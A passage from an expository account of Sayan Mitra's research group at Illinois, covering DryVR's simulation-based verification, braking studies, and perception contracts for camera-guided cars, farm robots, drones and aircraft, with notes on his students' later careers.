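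ln(gap at time *t* / starting gap) ≤ γ*t* + ln *K*.

The right-hand side is a straight line when plotted against time. Each pair of simulated runs gives points on this graph, and the program finds the lowest line that lies on or above them all. For *x*′ = −*x*, every point falls on the line −*t*, so *K* is 1 and γ is −1.

The line might be too low for a run that nobody simulated. Fan and colleagues calculate that with (1/ε) ln(1/δ) random samples, the function fails on less than a fraction ε of cases, with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, 691 samples give 99.9 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. Their proof assumes the line is fixed before sampling, but the program fits it to the samples, so a strict guarantee requires somewhat more samples.

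In practice, a few runs seemed to be enough. The group tested the learned functions on 1,000 new runs for each mode. Functions learned from more than 10 runs held at 96 per cent of the test points, and those learned from more than 20 held at over 99.9 per cent.

DryVR's "safe" result is therefore a proof only if the learned functions are correct, which the program cannot establish. The remaining failures might also be concentrated in a small, dangerous part of the starting set that random sampling can easily miss. But DryVR lets engineers analyse models that they previously could not.

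DryVR also eased the restriction to short periods. If a cycle of mode switches always ends in a state from which it was allowed to begin, analyzing it once covers any number of repetitions. In an engine example, the air-fuel ratio was between 14.68 and 14.71 at the start of a cycle and between 14.69 and 14.70 at the end, and the other variables also stayed within their starting ranges. The first version of DryVR accepted only mode graphs that had no loops and whose switches were triggered by time. Qi's version added loops and switches that depend on the vehicle's state, such as its distance from another car.

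### Emergency braking

In *Road to safe autonomy with data and formal reasoning* (2017), Fan, Qi and Mitra used DryVR to study rear-end collisions. In their scenario, two or three cars travel in one lane at the same speed. The leading car brakes, and each following car brakes after a reaction time. The cars count as unsafe if they come within two metres of each other. The vehicle model was a black-box simulator from the software company MathWorks.

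In one experiment, two cars travelled at 30 metres per second, and the rear car braked harder than the front one. The initial distance between them ranged from 40 to 50 metres and the reaction time from 0.7 to 2.4 seconds. Dividing these ranges into 10 and 17 intervals gave 170 combinations. For each one, DryVR either reported that all starting conditions were safe or computed an upper bound on the speed of impact. With a distance of 40 to 41 metres and a reaction time of 2.3 to 2.4 seconds, the bound was 17.5 metres per second.

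The ISO 26262 standard for car electronics defines risk as the combination of an accident's severity and its probability. To estimate this risk, Fan and colleagues weighted each impact speed by the probability of the corresponding distance and reaction time, taken from earlier traffic studies. They counted safe combinations as zero and got a weighted average of 2.86 metres per second. The calculation assumes that distance and reaction time are independent, though drivers who follow closely may also be more alert.

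At 22 metres per second, with reaction times of 1.8 to 1.9 seconds, two cars were safe if they started more than 44 metres apart. Adding a third car raised the minimum to 47 metres for the first gap and 49 metres for the second. Analysing each scenario took three to five seconds on a laptop, so a designer could compare many braking profiles in an afternoon.

The reaction time is a single number that covers everything between the leader's braking and the follower's response. The study assumes that the following car notices the danger within a known time.

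### The students of the period

Four doctoral students did much of the work in these years, and Mitra's homepage at ECE Illinois lists their later jobs. Taylor Johnson, who graduated in 2013, is an associate professor at Vanderbilt University. Johnson studied networks of identical machines and built Passel, a tool that searches for proofs that hold for any number of machines. Duggirala graduated in 2015 and is an assistant professor at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. His thesis also extended the simulation method to the order of events, and he used it to check a NASA protocol that warns pilots landing on parallel runways. Huang graduated in 2016 and works at the self-driving car company Waymo.

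Fan graduated in 2019 and is an assistant professor at MIT. She designed the algorithm that DryVR is built on, and her thesis, *Formal Methods for Safe Autonomy*, won the 2020 Doctoral Dissertation Award of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which ACM announced in 2021. Mitra's homepage dates the award to 2020, and his ECE Illinois faculty page dates it to 2021.

### Estimating a state from little data

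The rate at which neighbouring runs separate also determines how much information a controller needs. Suppose a sensor sends readings over a slow connection to a computer that tracks a system's state. If the system obeys *x*′ = *x*, uncertainty about the state doubles every 0.69 seconds. One bit can halve the uncertainty by indicating which half of the possible range contains the state, so the sensor must send about 1.44 bits per second to stop the uncertainty from growing. If the system obeys *x*′ = −*x*, the uncertainty shrinks without any data.

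Mitra and Liberzon, who had worked together on average dwell time, took up the general problem in *Entropy and Minimal Data Rates for State Estimation and Model Detection* (2016). Entropy here measures, roughly, how quickly the number of distinguishable runs grows with time. Model detection means using data to decide which of several models describes the system. They published a journal version in 2018. In 2017, Mitra and his student Hussein Sibai extended the work on data rates to systems that switch between modes, and in 2023 they extended it to systems with slowly changing inputs.

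Liberzon and Mitra's more recent papers concern localization, the problem of working out where a system is. They published *Indistinguishability in Localization and Control with Coarse Information* in 2025. Coarse information might tell a robot only which room it is in, so two positions in the same room would look identical. Moving can help, because the robot learns its position much more precisely when it passes through a doorway. Choosing movements for this purpose is called active localization. Their paper with Mitra's student Ege Yuceel on active localization for unstable systems, in which small errors grow, won the 2026 best paper award in the Foundations track of HSCC and ICCPS.

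## Vehicles that see through neural networks, 2018 to 2026

DryVR analyses what a vehicle will do once its controller has the positions of the vehicle and everything around it. A self-driving car usually has to estimate those positions from camera images, and from about 2019 Mitra turned his teaching and research towards the neural networks that do this. According to his homepage, he first taught a course on the principles of safe autonomy in spring 2019. His 2021 textbook is subtitled *A Path to Safe Autonomy*. Abraham, Mayne and colleagues (2022), in *Industry-track*, discussed the challenges of building autonomous systems around learned perception. At least four of the nine authors worked at Boeing, which also helped fund the group's research.

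### A sensor without a specification

The helicopter proof in Mitra's thesis assumed that the sensor's error stayed within fixed bounds. Nobody can offer such a bound for a camera and a neural network, because their errors depend on light, weather, the road surface and other objects in view. It is also unclear what would make a network correct. In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) call correctness "hard if not impossible to specify", since no formula defines which arrangements of pixels show a lane.

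Existing tools for verifying neural networks mostly check that small changes to a given image do not change the output much, and they have difficulty with large networks. In *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (2022), Hsieh, Li and colleagues note that the largest images in comparable work were black and white and 16 by 16 pixels, while their lane detector, LaneNet, takes colour images of 512 by 256.

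The requirement that the whole car stay in its lane is much easier to state. Mitra's group therefore started from that requirement and worked back to what the network has to achieve.

### How a perception contract works

A perception contract states how wrong the network's estimates may be while the whole system remains provably safe. The method has three steps:

1. Assume perfect perception, and prove with an invariant that the controller keeps the vehicle safe.
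2. Work out which wrong estimates the controller could act on without breaking the invariant. These form the contract.
3. Run the network on images for which the true state is known, and check whether its estimates meet the contract.

Suppose a car is *x* metres from the centre of its lane and must stay within 0.4 metres of it. The network's estimate is *x* + *e*, where *e* is the error. At each step the controller removes half of the offset it reads, so the next offset is

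*x* − 0.5(*x* + *e*) = 0.5*x* − 0.5*e*.

With perfect perception, the car's offset from the centre halves each time. If the car starts within 0.4 metres of the centre and the perception error is at most 0.4 metres in either direction, half the offset and half the error are at most 0.2 metres each, so the car always stays within 0.4 metres of the centre.

A contract can also allow different errors in different places. In the middle of the lane, this car can tolerate an error of 0.8 metres either way. At *x* = 0.4, the network's estimate of the offset can be up to 1.2 metres too high but only 0.4 metres too low, because a lower estimate would steer the car outwards.

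The third step is statistical. If 980 of 1,000 test images meet the bound, a standard inequality gives 95 per cent confidence that at least 94.1 per cent of all images from the same source would meet it. This holds only if the test images are an independent random sample from that source, and it does not prove that every image meets the bound. A car that processes 20 images a second and misses the bound on 2 per cent of them does so about 24 times a minute. Many of these misses would be harmless, but the proof no longer covers the car after the first one. Misses may also come in runs, for example when the sun shines into the camera for several seconds.

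More computing power would not turn this step into a proof. A contract relates the network's estimate to the true state of the world, which is not part of the image, so tools that verify networks have nothing to check the estimate against. Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues make this point in their 2025 survey of the field, *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*.

### Lane tracking and crop rows

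Hsieh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated electric car, the Polaris GEM e2, driving at 2.8 metres per second in a four-metre lane. They considered positions up to 1.2 metres from the centre and headings up to 15 degrees off, and divided this range into 40, 80 or 160 cells. The images showed three types of road, by day and at dawn.

For each cell, they fitted a linear formula to the network's typical estimate to correct for any consistent bias. They then used optimization software to find the largest circle around that estimate in which every value was safe for the controller to act on, which took seven to ten seconds per cell. CBMC, a checker for C programs, confirmed that the controller's code preserved the invariant for any estimate inside the circles.

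The group then measured how often LaneNet's estimates fell inside, a share they call precision, using at least 300 images per cell. With probability at least 0.9, the true precision is at most 6.2 percentage points below the measured one. With 160 cells, precision exceeded 90 per cent in several. Smaller cells and less varied roads both raised precision.

Precision was lowest in the middle of the lane, where the car is safest. The invariant required that a combined measure of offset and heading error never increase, but a centred car can hardly avoid a slight increase. In the worked example, the same rule would allow no error at *x* = 0. When the group required only that the measure stay below a fixed limit, precision was no longer low in the middle. It remained low at two corners of the range, where the car is far from the centre and in danger of leaving the lane.

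A simulated farm robot that drives between rows of crops gave similar results, with a different network, controller and vehicle model. The tests covered three growth stages of corn and two of tobacco.

Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading precision as the probability that the car is safe, because the test images covered positions and conditions evenly, while a real car encounters some far more often than others.

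### Contracts that fit the network more closely

A circle may poorly fit the safe estimates in a cell. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) instead represents the contract as a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on the true and estimated values. The tree must accept every safe estimate in the training data and no estimate that could break the invariant.

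A learning program proposes a tree, and a solver searches for an unsafe estimate that the tree accepts. If the solver finds one, the program adds it to the data as a negative example and tries again. When the solver finds none, the contract is complete. Rounding errors sometimes made the solver return false counterexamples. When it returned only those, the group accepted the contract, though they acknowledge that they had not strictly proved it safe.

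The lane-tracking experiment used 24,144 pairs of true and estimated values, divided into 40 regions. In 30 of these, every training estimate was safe under the relaxed invariant. The other ten contained some unsafe estimates. Astorga and colleagues also ran the 2022 method for comparison, at constant speed:

| | Hsieh and colleagues: circles | Astorga and colleagues: trees using errors only | Astorga and colleagues: trees using true and estimated values |
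|---|---|---|---|
| Regions with a contract | 40 of 40 | 38 of 40 | 33 of 40 |
| Average time per region | 5.3 s | 93.7 s | 97.6 s |
| Safe training estimates accepted, 30 safe regions | 94.7% | 100% | 99.98% |
| Safe training estimates accepted, 10 mixed regions | 50.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Test estimates classified correctly, 30 safe regions | 96.4% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Test estimates classified correctly, 10 mixed regions | 56.8% | 96.4% | 96.6% |

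The 2022 method is much faster than building the trees and always gives an answer, but in the mixed regions it rejects about half of the estimates that would have been safe. The trees cannot always be built. Trees using both values succeeded in all 40 regions when the speed was allowed to vary between 2.5 and 3 metres per second.

The car can still be unsafe in a mixed region that has a contract. Astorga and colleagues write that the lane tracker with its current network is "evidently not safe". When the car is at the edge of the road and facing outwards, LaneNet often fails and the controller drives the car off the road. The contract describes the estimates that would have kept it on the road.

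It can also expose errors that happen to do no harm. In one image, LaneNet detected two lanes on a three-lane road, so the estimate put the car in the left lane when it was in the rightmost. The invariant still held at low speed, but the same error would have broken it at higher speed. A monitor that checked only the car's position would have missed the error, whereas the contract rejects the estimate at any speed.

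The idea of contracts for perception has more than one source. Luca Carlone of MIT credited Mitra's team with introducing it, according to Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (January 2024). Hsieh and colleagues describe their work as similar in spirit to a 2018 white paper by Corina Păsăreanu, of Carnegie Mellon University and NASA Ames, and her co-authors. The white paper's approach was to prove properties of the network itself, but these were not always enough to make the whole system safe. Mitra's group derived the contract from the safety requirement, so meeting it is enough to make the system safe, but they could check whether the network met it only by testing.

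### Different light, different weather

Most of the evidence comes from simulators, where the true state is easy to record. On a real road, measuring it requires other instruments. Mitra and colleagues accept that guarantees based on a fixed set of images hold only while the vehicle stays within a narrow operational design domain, the range of conditions it was designed for.

Contracts can help find that range. Engineers start with a wide set of conditions and build a contract for it. If the safety proof fails or the network's estimates fall outside the contract, they narrow the conditions and try again, always keeping at least one condition in which the system is known to work. Yangge Li, Mitra and colleagues used this procedure in 2023 to find the light levels and sun angles at which a simulated aircraft could land safely by camera. They checked the landings with Verse, a Python library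 that Li and others in the group had written to compute reachable sets.

Li and Mitra continued this work with Chenxi Ji and others in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (2025). A contract based on a Lyapunov function can cover whether the vehicle approaches its target as well as whether it avoids danger.

Neither kind of contract covers a change in the images after testing, as Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, point out. Mitra worked on this problem with Ivan Ruchkin of the University of Florida, Jordan Peper and his own student Yan Miao. Their method replaces the yes-or-no contract with probabilities:

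1. From test data, estimate how likely each perception error is in each part of the state space. Record a range for each probability, since the data are limited.
2. Compute the lowest probability of safe behaviour that is consistent with those ranges.
3. Collect data in the new environment and calculate how likely it is that the error probabilities there still fall within the ranges.

The result is a pair of numbers, such as 80 per cent confidence that the system is safe at least 70 per cent of the time.

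In a simulated test, an agent had to reach a target whose position it could sense only with random errors. The guaranteed success rate from the starting corner was 69 per cent, though the agent always succeeded when conditions matched the original data. Peper and colleagues then added a constant bias to the sensor. In ten environments with large biases, the actual success rate fell to between 2.5 and 50.5 per cent, and the computed confidence that the old model still applied was zero. In four unchanged environments, that confidence was between 65 and 78 per cent.

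The separation is clear, but only for large changes. The group left out smaller biases because they could not be certain whether these environments still fit the model. The reported confidence is the median over all parts of the state space, so up to half of them may fit less well. The formal guarantee is based on a more conservative calculation.

### Correcting the estimate while driving

A contract gives the acceptable estimates for each true state, but a car on the road has only the estimate. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) uses an inverse contract, which takes an estimate and gives every true state that could have produced it.

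In the worked example, suppose the network reports an offset of 0.3 metres and its error is at most 0.4. The car could be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.7 metres from the centre, but the invariant rules out everything above 0.4. A cautious controller can steer as if the offset were 0.4, which moves the car 0.2 metres and leaves it somewhere between −0.3 and 0.2.

In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), Miao, Darir and Mitra applied this to a simulated car that follows its lane and keeps its distance from the vehicle in front. They trained a second network to produce a range of possible states from each estimate, and the controller acted on the riskiest of them. The tests combined three roads, three controllers and six kinds of weather.

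With perfect perception, the car completed all 54 scenarios safely. With the real perception networks, it was safe in the nine clear-weather scenarios and crashed or left its lane in the other 45. The correction made the car safe in 33 of those 45, or 73 per cent, and kept it safe in the nine clear-weather scenarios. In the corrected scenarios, the car took only 2.8 per cent longer on average than with perfect perception.

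The method provably preserves safety if the range of possible states always contains the true one. On new test data, the range contained the true state 91.2 per cent of the time, and all 12 failures occurred in scenarios where it sometimes missed the true state. The proof also requires a ranking of states by risk, such that any command that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. This condition is natural for braking but harder to satisfy for steering, because a correction that saves a car at the left edge of its lane could push a car at the right edge out of its lane.

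### Every image a camera could see

Testing a network on sample images leaves out the images in between. At the 2025 NeurIPS machine learning conference, Ji, Li, Zhong, Zhang and Mitra presented a method that bounds all the images a camera could record as it moves through a known scene. *Abstract Rendering* (2025), an earlier version, gives the example of using such bounds to prove that no object is visible while the camera pans through a certain angle.

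The method works on scenes made of Gaussian splats, which are soft, semi-transparent blobs of colour that together look like a photograph. A renderer computes each pixel by blending the blobs behind it from front to back. When the camera's position is uncertain, the order of the blobs can be uncertain too. Suppose a white blob and a black blob each let half the light through. The pixel has a brightness of 0.5 with the white one in front and 0.25 with the black one in front, so if either order is possible, the program must report a range from 0.25 to 0.5. With thousands of blobs, simply combining all possible orders makes the ranges too wide to be useful, and much of the work went into keeping them narrower.

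The bounds apply to the digital scene, which may differ from the real place. Mitra is continuing the research with Huan Zhang and Shenlong Wang. The National Science Foundation funds their project, which also covers geometry and generated video.

Realistic scenes are also useful for training. Miao, Shen and Mitra (2025) built *FalconGym*, a photorealistic simulator in which a drone learns to fly through gates using its camera. The trained controller then flew a real drone without further training, but it has not been proved safe. Miao and colleagues say it could fail if the real room looks too different from the simulated one, if the drone moves differently from the simplified model, or if data is delayed on its way to or from the computer on the ground.

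Two sequels followed in 2026. FalconGym 2.0 uses Gaussian splats, which let the designer edit the scene, and selects edits based on the drone's performance. FalconTrack deals with drones that follow a moving object, and automatically generates labelled training images.

### Aircraft, and what Mitra says about guarantees

In January 2024, Quanta Magazine reported that the aerospace company Sierra Nevada was testing the group's guarantees for landing a drone on an aircraft carrier, and that Boeing planned to use the methods that year when landing an experimental aeroplane. Dragos Margineantu, Boeing's AI chief technologist, said Boeing was working with Mitra on guarantees for aligning the plane with the runway and making sure the runway is clear. Simulations had shown an improvement in alignment. The article doesn't include results from the carrier trials, and it was published before the planned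 flight. Mitra's homepage still lists a Boeing project on the safety of learning-based control systems.

Margineantu also said that one of the biggest challenges would be finding out how uncertain the engineers' own estimates are. "Most errors happen when we do things that we think we know," he said. A contract protects against errors of a size that has been measured. If fog or glare makes the network worse than it was in any test, the proof is still valid, but its assumption is false. The later work on new environments and on correction addresses part of this problem, though both methods also depend on collecting data.

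Mitra told the magazine that people test "until they've exhausted their resources and patience". He claimed only that his team can prove the system is safe if the network's errors stay within certain bounds, and can give a statistical guarantee about whether, and to what degree, a particular network meets those bounds. The article leaves out that condition where it reports that the team had proved the safety of lane tracking and aircraft landing.

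Mitra directs the Center for Autonomy and says its mission is to "responsibly push these frontiers" while training engineers and scientists. He particularly emphasises work with real hardware, including a new vehicle for repeatable experiments in autonomous driving. Graduates of the master's programme have gone to companies such as Tesla, NVIDIA, Caterpillar and Rivian.

### Students and collaborators since 2020

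Chiao Hsieh, the lead author on the first contracts, completed his doctorate in 2023 and is a project assistant professor at Kyoto University. Sasa Misailovic co-wrote the 2022 paper and P. Madhusudan co-wrote the 2023 paper; both are at Illinois. Dawei Sun also graduated in 2023 and went to ByteDance. Li, Miao and Ji are still graduate students in the group.

Other students worked on problems without cameras. Hussein Sibai, who graduated in 2021 and is an assistant professor at Washington University in St. Louis, used symmetry to save computation. For example, if a drone behaves the same way wherever it starts, one reachable set can be reused for many starting positions. Kristina Miller, who graduated in 2024 and works at the Air Force Research Laboratory, developed methods for automatically constructing safe controllers. She also studied systems, including some for satellites, that switch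 to a safe backup controller when necessary. Ritwika Ghosh, a 2020 graduate now at the software company Bodo.ai, led the design of Koord, a language for programming and verifying groups of robots.
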